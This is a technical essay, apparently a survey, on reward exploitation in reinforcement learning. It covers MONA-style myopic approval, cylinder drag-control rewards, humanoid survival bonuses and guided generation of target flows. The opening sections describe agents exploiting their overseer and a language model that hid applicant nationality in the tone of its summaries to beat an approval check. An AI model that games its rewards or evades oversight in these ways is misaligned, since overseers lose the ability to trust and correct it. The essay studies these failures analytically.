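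Lindner accepts that a policy which exploits the overseer can be optimal under MONA. He argues that training is unlikely to find it, because the early steps of an exploit tend to look odd and so earn less approval than ordinary progress. Filan is not convinced, and describes an AI that makes chemicals and stumbles on one that makes the overseer slightly woozy and more generous. If the overseer foresees the higher rating and approves for that reason, each small step in the wrong direction earns more approval than the last. Lindner does not dispute the logic but doubts that such cases are common.

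Filan then says that the method is most vulnerable when the overseer can predict the high reward but not the trick that produces it. In Camera Dropbox, this would be someone who forecasts how many boxes will go in but forgets about the camera. An overseer who does not foresee the high reward will not approve of the set-up, and neither will one who foresees it and understands how it comes about.

A short calculation supports Ngo's scepticism about the horizon itself. Write $M(s,a)$ for the total of reward and approval, and define a new reward

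$$\tilde r(s,a) = M(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} M(s',a')\right]$$

with the last term set to zero when the episode ends. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of $\tilde r$ over the whole episode has $M(s,a)$ as its optimal Q-values, so its best policy is the same as the one-step agent's. A long horizon can therefore be harmless if the reward is right, and a one-step horizon protects only as well as the approval does. The case for MONA has to be that people judge actions more reliably than they write rewards for outcomes. This is plausible for CoastRunners, where anyone watching would have disapproved of another turn round the lagoon. It is less obvious for tasks in which the value of an action becomes clear only much later.

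In the loan task from the DeepMind experiments, a language model summarises an application and then decides on it from the summary alone. Using the applicant's nationality raises the reward, but the designers do not want it used. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval for a summary on its outcome, by having a separate, frozen model make the decision and scoring the result. The trained model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, so the exploit returned even though the horizon was still one step.

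They describe several ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. In the first, overseers ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. In the second, they predict how useful the action will be to the agent, and in the third, they delegate that prediction to a market or a research team. The next two compute approval by completing the task in a simulator, first with the overseer acting and then with the agent. In the last, the overseer lets the agent finish the task in the real environment and passes back the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

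Heath made a first attempt to replace the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. He trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and one to predict whether it would lead to exploitation, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best run showed no exploitation, but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, as Heath acknowledges, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to exploit anything. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each configuration once. He reran the value-iteration experiment, but took his figures for ordinary PPO and perfect approval from the released data instead of doing a full new run.

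His set-up also departs from the purpose of MONA, because a classifier that predicts exploitation needs examples that somebody has already labelled as exploitation. The original experiment has a similar limitation, since its approval came from a policy that already pushed in only one box. The runs with noisy or no approval show that the overseer need not be accurate, but neither his work nor the original tests an overseer who shares the designer's blind spot in Camera Dropbox.

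### One step in a machine with inertia

An action in the grid world moves the agent immediately, whereas a force on a physical machine changes its velocity first and its position later. Suppose a controller accelerates a cart at 5 m/s² for one time step of 0.02 s. This changes the cart's speed by 0.1 m/s but its position by only 1 mm. If the cart then coasts for a second, the same push moves it another 100 mm. A one-step reward for position therefore reflects about 1% of the push's effect on position over that time.

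The immediate reward can favour the wrong action. Suppose the cart is moving towards a target at 1 m/s and has 0.1 m to go. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs exactly 0.1 m and 10 time steps to stop, so it has to start braking now. In the next step it will move 19 mm closer if it brakes, 20 mm closer if it coasts and 21 mm closer if it accelerates. A one-step reward for closeness therefore favours accelerating, which makes the cart overshoot.

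The controller then brakes only if the approval favours braking by enough to outweigh those 2 mm. An overseer who can supply such scores for every position and speed has already solved most of the control problem. This is easy for a cart, but no person can say whether a particular set of torques over the next 0.02 s will help a humanoid with dozens of joints stay upright.

The obvious substitutes bring back the problem. A designer could run the simulator forward after each action and use the result as approval, but Farquhar and colleagues place this near the unsafe end of their range. A critic trained on the coded reward would be no better, because its estimates include whatever the agent can gain by exploiting that reward. Filan makes the same point about using the reward's true action values as approval, which reproduces ordinary training. Separately, a short horizon may still limit the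 harm from an inaccurate dynamics model.

A designer can also make the step longer. Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a walking robot, this might be a whole footstep, with a lower-level controller handling the torques. A person can judge whether a foot has landed in a sensible place, and half a second is long enough for the forces to have had an effect. The detonation controllers with the longest action interval worked somewhat like this. However, any exploit short enough to fit inside the footstep becomes a single-step exploit, which MONA does not prevent.

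## Drag reduction in simulated fluids: what is averaged over time and space

In a fluid, as with the cart, a push has most of its effect later. In *Artificial Neural Networks Trained Through Deep Reinforcement Learning Discover Control Strategies* (2018), Rabault, Kuchta and colleagues trained a controller to reduce the drag on a cylinder. They describe this as the first use of deep reinforcement learning for active flow control. Their reward averages the forces on the cylinder over time, and later studies with many actuators also average over space. Averaging discards information, so a controller could score well through motion that the average does not capture.

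### A cylinder with two jets

A stream flowing past a cylinder sheds vortices from the two sides in turn. The vortices lower the pressure behind the cylinder, which adds to the *drag*, the force along the stream. They also push the cylinder from side to side with a force that engineers call *lift*, whichever way it points. Both forces appear here as unitless coefficients, calculated by dividing each force by a reference force.

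Rabault and colleagues simulated this flow in two dimensions at a Reynolds number of 100. The Reynolds number compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity, and at 100 the vortices form a regular pattern. Two small jets on opposite sides of the cylinder can blow fluid out or suck it in. The controller receives velocities from 151 probes around and behind the cylinder. It sets the strength of the jets 80 times in each episode, which covers about six cycles of vortex shedding. The reward is

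$$r_t = -\langle C_D \rangle_T - 0.2\,|\langle C_L \rangle_T|$$

where $C_D$ and $C_L$ are the drag and lift coefficients and the angle brackets stand for an average over the last shedding cycle. The training program maximises the discounted sum of these rewards.

Drag rises and falls twice in each cycle, so a reward based on one instant would depend partly on when the program took the reading. Averaging over a cycle removes most of that variation, and Rabault and colleagues found that it made learning faster and more stable. Each reward then covers about 13 actions, because each action lasts 7.5% of a cycle. With $\gamma = 0$, the program would train each action on a score that the action had hardly influenced.

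For the first 11 time units, or 44 actions, the trained controller used the jets fairly strongly and moved the flow into a calmer state. It then kept the flow there with much weaker jets. When the researchers switched off these weak corrections, the original flow soon returned. The controller reduced the mean drag coefficient by 8%, from 3.205 to about 2.95. For comparison, Rabault and colleagues simulated half of the cylinder with a mirror boundary along the middle, which prevents vortex shedding, and obtained a drag coefficient of 2.93. The controller therefore removed about 93% of the drag that vortex shedding adds.

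### What the lift penalty prevents

Without the lift term in the reward, the controller reduced drag by up to about 18%, depending on the simulation set-up, but also produced a large lift. Rabault and colleagues call this "cheating", because such a sideways force would be harmful in most practical applications. It is reward exploitation rather than a simulator exploit, because the resulting flow obeys the same equations as the intended one.

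A reduction of 18% from 3.205 would bring the drag coefficient down to about 2.63, well below the 2.93 of the mirrored flow. The controller therefore cannot have achieved this just by stopping the vortices. It must also have changed the underlying flow, presumably by making it lopsided. Designers can use the mirrored simulation as an easy check, because a drag coefficient below its value suggests that the controller has found something other than the intended solution.

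Simple arithmetic shows how much lift the penalty tolerates. The intended flow has little mean lift and scores about −2.95. The cheat scores $-2.63 - 0.2L$, where $L$ is the size of the mean lift. It therefore earns more only if

$$L < \frac{2.95 - 2.63}{0.2} = 1.6$$

For scale, lift in the uncontrolled flow peaks at about 1.02, according to a comparison in *Dynamic feature-based deep reinforcement learning for flow control of circular cylinder* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023). Rabault and colleagues do not give the lift for the controller that exploited the reward. If the 18% came from the same set-up, that lift was probably above 1.6, since the penalty was enough to eliminate the exploit.

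The shape of the penalty also matters. If the flow is symmetric, leaning it slightly to either side has the same effect on drag, so a small lean can change the drag only in proportion to the square of the lean. The penalty is proportional to the mean lift itself, so near zero it outweighs any reduction in drag from leaning, like the speed penalty that stopped Bora's humanoid from creeping. The protection is imperfect here because the cylinder sits slightly off-centre in its channel.

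As with the waveless state of the detonation engine, a shorter horizon would not remove the incentive to exploit the reward. The intended flow took 44 actions to establish, so a very short horizon could keep the controller from learning it.

### Physical limits on the jets

Rabault and colleagues also built several limits into the simulation. One jet must suck in exactly as much fluid as the other blows out, which is more realistic than adding fluid to the stream and keeps the jets from reducing drag by propulsion. The jets also point at right angles to the stream, so they cannot push the cylinder directly upstream. Neither rule prevents the cheat, because one jet can still blow steadily while the other sucks.

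A cap keeps each jet below 6% of the flow that would pass through the cylinder's cross-section. Stronger jets would be unrealistic, and they could make the numerical solution unstable because fluid would cross mesh cells too quickly for the time step. The intended controller peaked at about 2% and later used only 0.6%, so the cap did not restrict it.

The third limit smooths the commands. Each action $a$ lasts for 50 simulation steps, and at every one of them the jet closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the commanded value:

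$$c_{s+1} = c_s + 0.1\,(a - c_s)$$

The jet covers half the gap to its commanded value in about 7 steps and 99.5% of it in 50. The smoothing therefore prevents sudden jumps in pressure and velocity but still lets the jet nearly reach each commanded value before the next command arrives. Before Rabault and colleagues introduced the long actions and the smoothing, the controller learned nothing. Training starts with random commands, and rapid random changes presumably cancelled out before they could affect the vortices.

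All of these limits restrict the motions that the simulation allows. The cheat stayed within them, so preventing it required the lift penalty, which changes how well the allowed motions score.

### Steady lift and swinging lift

The formula of Rabault and colleagues averages the lift and then takes the absolute value, so lift that swings evenly from side to side averages to zero over a cycle and incurs no penalty. *Applying Deep Reinforcement Learning to Active Flow Control in Turbulent Conditions* (Ren, Rabault and Tang, 2020) instead averages the absolute value of the lift over the duration of one action, so these swings are penalised too. In the uncontrolled flow at a Reynolds number of 100, the mean of the absolute lift is about 0.65, whereas the absolute value of the mean lift should be close to zero.

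Researchers have also chosen quite different weights. The last column of this table gives the result of the calculation above for each weight, using the same two drag values.

| Study, at Reynolds number 100 | Weight on lift | Lift that the weight penalises | Extra lift at which the cheat stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.1 | Size of the mean over one control period | 3.2 |
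| Rabault and colleagues | 0.2 | Size of the mean over one shedding cycle | 1.6 |
| Ren and colleagues, first setting | 0.2 | Mean size over one action | 1.6 |
| Ren and colleagues, second setting | 1 | Mean size over one action | 0.32 |

Ren and colleagues compared their two weights directly. With a weight of 0.2, one jet kept blowing while the other kept sucking, and a sideways force acted on the cylinder. With a weight of 1, the lift fluctuated around zero. Drag fell by 7.63% and 7.47% in two examples with the lower weight and by 7.13% in one with the higher weight. The largest difference between the weights is half a percentage point, or about 0.016 in the drag coefficient. At a weight of 0.2, this gain would offset the penalty for an increase of at most 0.08 in the mean absolute lift. The lower weight therefore seems to have left a small version of the exploit in place, and removing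 it increased drag only slightly. Three examples are too few to measure the effect precisely.

Taking the absolute value first may have contributed to this. Suppose the lift still swings between −0.1 and 0.1 and the controller adds a steady lift of 0.05. The absolute value of the mean rises by 0.05, but the mean absolute value rises by only about 0.008, because the added lift makes the swings smaller on one side and larger on the other. A penalty on the mean absolute value therefore has little effect on a small steady lift, while a penalty on the absolute value of the mean has no effect on the swings. A designer who wants to avoid both problems has to penalise steady lift as well as swings.

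At a Reynolds number of 1,000, the flow becomes chaotic and the ratio of lift to drag rises about 3.3-fold. Ren and colleagues trained six controllers at this Reynolds number with the weight of 1, and these reduced drag by between 27.4% and 34.2%. The three that started from a controller trained at Reynolds number 100 had a mean lift closer to zero than the three trained from scratch. In a mirrored simulation, the greatest reduction obtainable by stopping the vortices was about 46%, so none of the six showed that warning sign.

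Ren and colleagues also checked their controllers in a way that helps detect simulator exploits. They trained six controllers on a coarse, fast simulation with errors of about 5% in drag and 7% in lift, then tested them in a much finer one. A controller that exploited the coarse simulation's errors would probably have lost its advantage in the finer one, but all six still reduced drag substantially.

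Wang and colleagues kept the lift term to rule out the 18% solution. Even with a low weight on that term, they obtained a drag reduction of about 8%, which matches the intended solution. They stopped training when the drag had settled, although the lift in some runs had not, because they considered lift only a penalty. This is a reasonable way to confirm that the controller has learned to reduce drag, but a weaker test of whether the penalty has limited lift.

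### Jets held at their limits

In *Toward Fully Stabilized Flow Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jia and Xu (2026) tested five jet positions on the cylinder and raised the Reynolds number from 100 to 400. Their basic reward was the drag of the uncontrolled flow, minus the current drag, minus a weighted penalty on the size of the lift. At Reynolds number 100, all five positions reduced drag by 8% and left almost no lift. At higher Reynolds numbers, the results depended strongly on jet position.

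The largest drag reductions came with fluctuating lift. The angles below are measured from the downstream direction, so jets at 75° sit slightly towards the rear.

| Reynolds number | Position of jets | Drag reduction | Mean lift | Standard deviation of lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75° | 31% | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| 300 | 90° | 28% | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 75° | 37% | 0.05 | 1.07 |
| 400 | 105° | 33% | 0.15 | 0.36 |

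Jia and Xu describe the controllers at 75° as sacrificing stable lift for lower drag and compare them with the cheating that Rabault and colleagues reported. The mean lift at 75° is close to zero, so a penalty on the size of the mean would hardly have reflected the swings in lift. The controllers produced this result by varying the jets' flow widely. At Reynolds number 300, the standard deviation of that flow was 1.11 at 75°, compared with 0.03 at 90°.

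A second failure looked more like the original cheat. With the jets at 105° and a Reynolds number of 400, one controller set them to their greatest permitted strength. Drag fell considerably, but lift rose to its maximum. Jia and Xu call this a "shortcut". It appeared in one of four training set-ups:

| Set-up | Reward | Readings the controller receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Original | Latest only | Unsteady forces and rapidly changing jets |
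| Tuned training settings | Original | Latest only | Shortcut |
| Reshaped reward | More weight on stability and lift | Latest only | Unsteady forces and rapidly changing jets |
| Reshaped reward and history | More weight on stability and lift | A series over time | Steady forces, low drag and weak jets |

The basic and tuned set-ups had the same reward, so the shortcut must have been available in both. Only the tuned controller learned it, after Jia and Xu had changed settings such as how much the controller explores and how much each update can change it. Better training can therefore reveal an exploit that would otherwise go unnoticed. A designer who tested only the basic set-up would have seen the controller perform badly and might have missed the fault in the reward.

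The reshaped reward subtracts a new term proportional to the standard deviations of drag and lift over a shedding cycle, which penalises the swings seen at 75°. It does little against jets that stay at their limits, because a lift that remains at its maximum has a standard deviation of zero. The penalty on the size of the mean lift has to discourage those jets. Jia and Xu do not state the weights, so the break-even lift cannot be calculated here, unlike in the earlier studies. They also did not combine the tuned settings with the reshaped reward, so it is unclear whether the new reward alone would have removed the shortcut.

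The history of readings also mattered, since the controller still failed to steady the flow with the reshaped reward alone. It takes a series of pressure readings to show how the vortices are moving. Wang and colleagues had found something similar at Reynolds number 100. With four sensors on the cylinder's surface, a controller that received only the latest readings reduced drag by 6.4%, and adding readings from the previous 30 steps raised the reduction to about 8%. Unsteady lift can therefore result from poor information as well as from a faulty reward.

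With both changes, Jia and Xu's best controllers reduced drag by 28% at Reynolds number 300 and 34% at 400, and they suppressed the lift almost completely. The controllers with swinging lift had reduced drag by 31% and 37%, about three percentage points more. The original reward had encouraged controllers to gain this extra reduction by letting the lift swing.

### Rewards for many actuators

With many actuators, the designer also has to choose between local and global rewards. In an early case mentioned by Ren and colleagues, Belus and colleagues (2019) used an array of jets to steady a thin film of liquid. Waves on such a film behave in much the same way everywhere, so the same control rule can work for every jet. Belus and colleagues could therefore train a shared network on what happened near each jet, with a local reward for each, and adding jets did not make the network's task any larger.

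A local reward is useful mainly because it simplifies credit assignment. Suppose each of 256 actuators tries a random change that affects only its own region. A global average divides each actuator's effect by 256. The combined effect of the other 255 varies about 16 times as much as the effect of any one actuator, because the spread of a sum of independent random effects grows with the square root of their number. A local reward removes this noise by leaving out the other regions.

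A local reward does not measure damage elsewhere. A jet on a falling film could calm the liquid beside it by sending a larger wave downstream, which would raise the local reward while making the film as a whole rougher. This would be reward exploitation in space, similar to the exploitation in time that produces swinging lift.

Suárez and colleagues mixed the two kinds for jets spaced along a three-dimensional cylinder, giving a weight of 0.8 to the local reward and 0.2 to the global one. A rough calculation suggests that a global share of this size gives little protection. Suppose there are ten segments, the global reward is their average, and one jet improves its own segment by 1 while making the others worse by $x$ in total. Its mixed reward changes by

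$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times \frac{1 - x}{10} = 0.82 - 0.02x$$

The change harms the cylinder as a whole once $x$ exceeds 1, but it still raises the jet's reward as long as $x$ is below 41. If the global reward were the sum over segments instead, that limit would be 5. Readers therefore learn little from the stated weights unless they also know how the designer scaled each part of the reward. A real jet may be unable to harm its neighbours that much, in which case the physics would make the mixture safe.

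Some goals need actuators to work together. In Rayleigh–Bénard convection, a fluid heated from below turns over in cells that carry heat upwards. Vignon, Rabault and colleagues (2023) divided the heated floor into segments and trained a controller shared by the segments to reduce this heat transfer. It learned to merge neighbouring cells. A single controller that set all the segments at once did not learn an effective policy in the same number of episodes. This is good evidence for sharing what each segment learns, but it does not isolate the effect of a local reward, because the single controller also had to choose many more values at once. Merging cells changes the flow over several segments, so a reward measured over only one segment would leave out part of the benefit.

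Controllers can also learn from a purely global reward, as the detonation controllers with 16 segments did. The next study used the same kind of reward for 256 actuators.

### A target for the whole flow

Mahajan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-DRIFT*, simulated turbulent flow over a wall, where friction causes the drag. Each of 256 points on the wall can blow or suck fluid. All the points share one network, which receives two velocity readings from just above each point. The program subtracts the average action from every point, so that no net fluid enters the channel. In the standard method, every point receives the same reward,

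$$r = 1 - \frac{\tau_w}{\tau_{w,0}}$$

where $\tau_w$ is the friction averaged over the whole wall and $\tau_{w,0}$ is its value without control.

Mahajan and colleagues argue that a controller can exploit this spatial average and earn a high reward "without genuine flow control". They instead reward the controller for bringing the whole flow close to a target. To produce the target, they trained a generative model on 22,050 pairs of flow states, with the two states in each pair separated by a short interval. The pairs came from uncontrolled flow, a classical control rule and an earlier learned controller. The model takes the present flow state and generates a plausible state for the end of the interval.

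A second network estimates the reward that a partly generated state will lead to, and its gradient steers the generation towards low friction and low jet energy. The resulting state stays fixed as the target for eight control steps. At each step, the controller's reward depends on the root-mean-square error (RMSE) between the actual flow and the target. After training, the controller no longer needs the generative model. This setup is a little like MONA's in that a separate evaluator looks ahead and guides the controller, but here the evaluator optimises the coded reward.

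The results below are averages over six starting states that Mahajan and colleagues kept out of training. The figures after ± are standard deviations across those states.

| Controller | What its reward measures | Drag reduction | Jet energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical rule | No reward | 35.2% ± 10.1 | 0.007 |
| Learned | Average friction | 42.1% ± 12.7 | 0.369 |
| Learned | Average friction and average jet energy | 42.9% ± 11.8 | 0.006 |
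| Policy-DRIFT | Distance from the target flow | 49.0% ± 11.7 | 0.010 |

The controller trained on friction alone did behave badly, using far more energy than the others. The energy measure is half the average cube of the jet speed, relative to a reference speed that is also the limit for each jet. If every jet ran at its limit, the measure would be 0.5, so the controller's value of 0.369 is about 74% of the maximum. As with the cylinder's shortcut, the jets were running close to their limits.

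The controller wasted energy because its reward did not penalise energy use. When Mahajan and colleagues added average jet energy to the reward, energy use fell by a factor of about 60 and drag reduction stayed the same. Both terms in the new reward are still spatial averages, so the original waste does not show that spatial averaging was to blame.

The total friction force on the wall equals the average friction multiplied by the wall's area, so a controller that lowers the average also lowers the drag, even if it lowers friction by 80% on one half of the wall and 20% on the other. Averaging over the wall loses important information only if the designer cares where the friction falls. Averaging the cylinder's lift over time does lose important information, because swings in lift can damage a structure.

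The RMSE is itself based on a spatial average, since the program squares the error at each point, averages the squares and takes the root. Squaring has the advantage that a positive error in one place cannot cancel a negative error elsewhere. But it does not force the controller to follow the target evenly, contrary to what Mahajan and colleagues suggest, because an error of 1 everywhere gives the same RMSE as an error of 2 over a quarter of the flow and none in the rest.

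The fairest comparison is between *Policy-DRIFT* and the controller rewarded for low friction and low energy, because both pursue the same overall goal. *Policy-DRIFT* reduced drag by 6.1 percentage points more and used about 1.6 times as much energy. If the six results for each method are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference in drag reduction is about 7 points, so chance could explain the difference. Both methods used the same six starting states, so a state-by-state comparison might give a clearer answer, but it cannot be made from the published averages. Mahajan and colleagues also chose the guidance strength by comparing results on six held-out states, and the figures for the chosen setting are the same as those for the main result. This probably makes *Policy-DRIFT* look somewhat better than it is.

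The reward still acts through the choice of target, and it can be exploited there. Mahajan and colleagues first applied the steering correction after each step of the generative model. The predicted drag reduction rose to nearly 100% within a few steps, and the generated flows were physically impossible. They call this reward hacking. When they applied the correction before each step instead, the generative model could pull the altered state back towards flows like those in its training data. The protection therefore comes from what the model has learned about realistic flows.

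Stronger guidance also made the final controller worse. Mahajan and colleagues tried four strengths:

| Guidance strength | Drag reduction | Drag reduction minus jet energy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.0% | 0.480 |
| 10 | 47.2% | 0.457 |
| 20 | 36.6% | 0.362 |
| 30 | 35.7% | 0.351 |

The last column, calculated from the reported averages, is the quantity the guidance is meant to raise. Stronger guidance towards higher values in the generated targets lowered it in the controlled flow. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the loss of drag reduction to a shift towards lower jet energy, but the energy saved is far too small to offset that loss. Strong guidance may instead produce targets that the second network scores too highly or that the jets cannot reach.

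## Simulated walkers: jerky gaits and standing still for the survival bonus

Rewards for simulated walkers usually include a penalty on effort, but it is often too small to matter beside the other terms. A larger problem is the bonus that a walker earns for every time step it stays upright. The walker earns this bonus whether or not it moves forward, so a controller may earn more by standing still than by walking and falling.

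### What a walker earns at each step

Humanoid-v5 is a widely used simulated robot with 17 motors. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, give its usual reward as

$$r = 1.25\,v + 5\cdot[1 \le z \le 2] - (z - z^*)^2 - 0.1\sum_i a_i^2$$

where $v$ is forward speed, $z$ the height of the torso in metres, $z^*$ its target height and $a_i$ the command to motor $i$. The term in square brackets is 1 while the torso is between 1 m and 2 m high and 0 otherwise. Each step lasts 0.015 s. An episode ends when the torso leaves that range, or after 1,000 steps (15 s).

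Each command lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so running all 17 motors at full strength lowers the reward by only $0.1 \times 17 \times 0.4^2 = 0.27$ points per step. The robot can make up for this by moving 0.22 m/s faster. The formula does not measure smoothness, symmetry or use of the knees. Two gaits with the same speed, height and effort receive the same reward at every step, so the style of motion is left open whether the controller maximises the reward for the next step or the sum over many steps.

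Fu and colleagues trained eight controllers on this reward. All eight walked at 0.84 m/s or faster, but with locked knees and rapidly changing joint speeds.

### When standing still earns more

Suppose a robot earns 5 points per time step by standing still and 6.25 by walking at 1 m/s, ignoring effort. Standing for a full episode of 1,000 time steps earns 5,000 points. A robot that walks and falls after 200 time steps earns 1,250, even though it earned more at every step until then. It would have to stay up for 800 time steps to match the standing robot's total.

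Under this reward, a robot that walks for the whole episode earns 6,250 points, more than one that stands still. But a controller that cannot yet walk without falling earns the most by standing still. Training may settle on standing still because the first clumsy attempts at walking shorten the episode and lower the return.

The optimisation horizon changes how long the walker has to stay up before walking earns more:

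| Discount factor | Steps needed to match standing still | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 | 0.2 s |
| 0.99 | 161 | 2.4 s |
| 0.998 | 589 | 8.8 s |
| 1 (no discounting) | 800 | 12 s |

A shorter horizon helps here because it gives less weight to the bonuses the walker would lose by falling, but this also weakens the incentive to avoid falling. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.5% of its value, so a fall that far ahead, though less than a second away, would have little effect on training.

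### A machine-written reward

Fu and colleagues trained three controllers for 10 million steps with Eureka, a method in which a language model writes the reward as program code and revises it over several rounds of testing. They then ran each controller for 50 episodes. The robots swung their legs quickly but finished less than 3 mm from where they had started, with the torso at standing height. Fu and colleagues call this reward exploitation and attribute it to a reward that did not penalise standing in place.

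The description of the robots as collecting the survival bonus indefinitely overstates how stable they were. Only 5 of the 150 episodes reached the limit of 1,000 steps, and the three controllers' average episode lengths ranged from 215 to 437 steps, or about 3 to 7 s.

An earlier comparison, after 2.6 million training steps, resembles the example above. Text2Reward is another method in which a language model writes the reward. PPO here means ordinary training on the hand-written reward. The reward per step is the return divided by the episode length.

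| Controller | Steps per episode | Reward per step | Return | Joint acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 186 | 4.72 | 879 | 1,015 |
| PPO | 127 | 5.26 | 667 | 933 |
| Text2Reward | 116 | 5.38 | 626 | 944 |
| PhySA | 74 | 4.37 | 322 | 693 |

Fu and colleagues interpret these returns using the standard bonus of 5 points per step. On that reading, the controllers trained with PPO and Text2Reward moved forward, since they earned more than the bonus, but they fell sooner than Eureka's and ended with lower returns. Eureka's lead over PPO is 32% without discounting, but only about 5% at the $\gamma = 0.99$ used in training, assuming that each controller earned its reward evenly over the episode.

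These figures do not establish that the reward Eureka wrote ranked standing above walking. If it included anything for speed, a stable walk might still have earned more, even without a penalty for standing still. Part of the fault would then lie in training, as it did with the grid-world agent that headed for a pit. Scoring a good walker on Eureka's reward would directly test whether standing earned more.

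### How an offset changes the task

A survival bonus is an *offset*, a constant added to the reward at every step. If an episode lasts $T$ steps, an offset of $c$ changes the return by

$$c + \gamma c + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}c = \frac{c}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^T\frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

If all episodes had the same length, the offset would add the same amount to every policy's return and could not change which policy is best. But when a fall ends the episode, the policy affects the episode length $T$, so a positive offset favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

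The first term on the right-hand side is the same for every policy, and the second is equivalent to a penalty of $c/(1-\gamma)$ at the moment of the fall. A bonus of 5 points per step therefore acts like a penalty of 500 points at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 2,500 at $\gamma = 0.998$, so lengthening the horizon in this way without changing the reward makes the penalty five times as large. This assumes that the training program does not treat reaching the time limit as a fall. Some designers combine a bonus with an explicit penalty. *RuN* (2025), which trains a humanoid to walk naturally, lists a bonus of 1 per step and a penalty of 200 for ending the episode early. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bonus would add the equivalent of another 100 to that penalty.

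Penalties create the opposite incentive, which is to end the episode early. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plots how the score varies with the controller's movements in a simple balancing task. When the reward consisted only of penalties and a fall ended the episode, a quick fall became a false optimum. Adding a survival bonus removed it. The paper warns against carelessly mixing positive and negative terms whenever the robot can end the episode, and suggests positive rewards as the default.

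The right sign for the reward depends on why episodes end. For a landing task, *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) keeps every reward at or below zero, because an episode usually ends when the agent has landed, and it should not delay landing.

Learning rewards with the wrong sign can also make a method look better than it is. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for this with a three-state task. The agent can move back and forth between two of the states until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. Each step earns a reward of 1 in the first version of the task, so the agent should keep moving, and −1 in the second, so it should leave. A method that wrongly learns negative rewards for all states does well in the second version and badly in the first, so testing only on the second would hide the fault.

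Fu and colleagues accidentally made their reward favour falling when they moved it to the Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid. The code still gave the survival bonus only when the torso was at least 1.1 m high, but the G1 stands 0.793 m tall, so it never received the bonus and instead lost 10 points at every step. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot would have lost 1,000 points by staying up indefinitely, compared with about 180 by falling after 20 steps. Scaling the threshold to the robot's height fixed this, and the robot then received the bonus on 94.1% of steps.

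### When falling does not end the task

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, examined what happens when falling does not end the task. In one set of experiments, a robot that fell lost 10 points and returned to its starting position, and the rewards it earned afterwards still counted. They compared controllers trained this way with controllers trained on ordinary episodes, and ran both for 10,000 steps with resets after falls. These are the results for the humanoid with four common learning algorithms:

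| Algorithm | Reward per step, trained on episodes | Falls | Reward per step, trained with resets | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 5.68 | 44 | 6.12 | 331 |
| TD3 | 5.67 | 0.4 | 7.92 | 112 |
| SAC | 6.16 | 1.4 | 8.01 | 164 |
| PPO | 5.30 | 66 | 7.65 | 172 |

The controllers trained with resets earned more reward, and they fell more often with every algorithm. In an ordinary episode, a robot that falls loses every later survival bonus. With resets, it soon goes back to collecting the bonus and loses little besides the 10-point penalty, so the bonus does little to discourage falls. For the SAC controller, 164 falls reduced its reward by about 0.16 points per step, far less than the 1.85 points it gained by moving more aggressively.

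A larger penalty reduced falls, often with little loss of reward. With SAC, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut the number of falls from 215 to 2, while the reward per step, not counting penalties, barely changed (7.64 to 7.61). With PPO, the same change only cut falls from 202 to 112, and the reward dropped from 7.66 to 6.28.

In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Wan and colleagues found that it can still ruin learning. When they added 100 to every reward, humanoid controllers trained with PPO lost 46% of their advantage over random commands, and those trained with the other three algorithms ended up worse than random.

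At $\gamma = 0.99$, an offset of 100 adds 10,000 to each of the critic's estimates of the return. The differences that identify good actions don't change, so errors that are small relative to the total can hide them. Raising $\gamma$ has a similar effect because it also increases the part of the estimates that all actions share. When Wan and colleagues raised it from 0.99 to 0.999, the humanoid controllers lost between 42% and 75% of their advantage over random commands, but a simulated swimmer improved greatly with two of the algorithms.

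*Reward centering* reduces the problem by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. Wan and colleagues found that it removed all the harm from offsets and much of the harm from a high discount factor. It also helped without any added offset. With DDPG and TD3, it roughly doubled the humanoid's advantage over random commands, perhaps because the survival bonus already works as an offset. But in an ordinary walking episode, the same subtraction would cancel much of the incentive to stay upright.

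### Averaging the reward over time

Another way to stop a controller from profiting by prolonging an episode is to divide its total reward by the length of the episode. Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *InfCoiL*, do this in a system that moves simulated people and the objects they handle. A planner generates short stretches of motion, and a controller tries to carry them out in a physics simulator. The program scores each plan by the whole sequence that results:

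$$R^{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R^t_{\text{trans}} + R_{\text{task}}$$

$R^t_{\text{trans}}$ measures how closely the body and object follow the plan at step $t$, and $R_{\text{task}}$ is a single reward or penalty at the end. Zou and colleagues average $R^t_{\text{trans}}$ over the steps so that the planner cannot gain by making sequences longer, but training still sums the controller's reward over time.

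Averaging the reward over steps would reverse the result for the walker above. Standing still averages 5 points per step and walking averages 6.25, even if the robot falls after 200 steps. But falling would then carry no penalty, and a robot could even raise its average by ending the episode just before a difficult stretch. *InfCoiL* relies on the final term to prevent this. The term penalises sequences that end early through failure as well as those that run out of time.

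The same weakness affects averages used to evaluate controllers. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) measures walking quality partly by dividing total reward by the number of steps before a fall. Every method scores higher on this measure than on one that counts the time lost to falls, but the best method in each comparison is the same on both.

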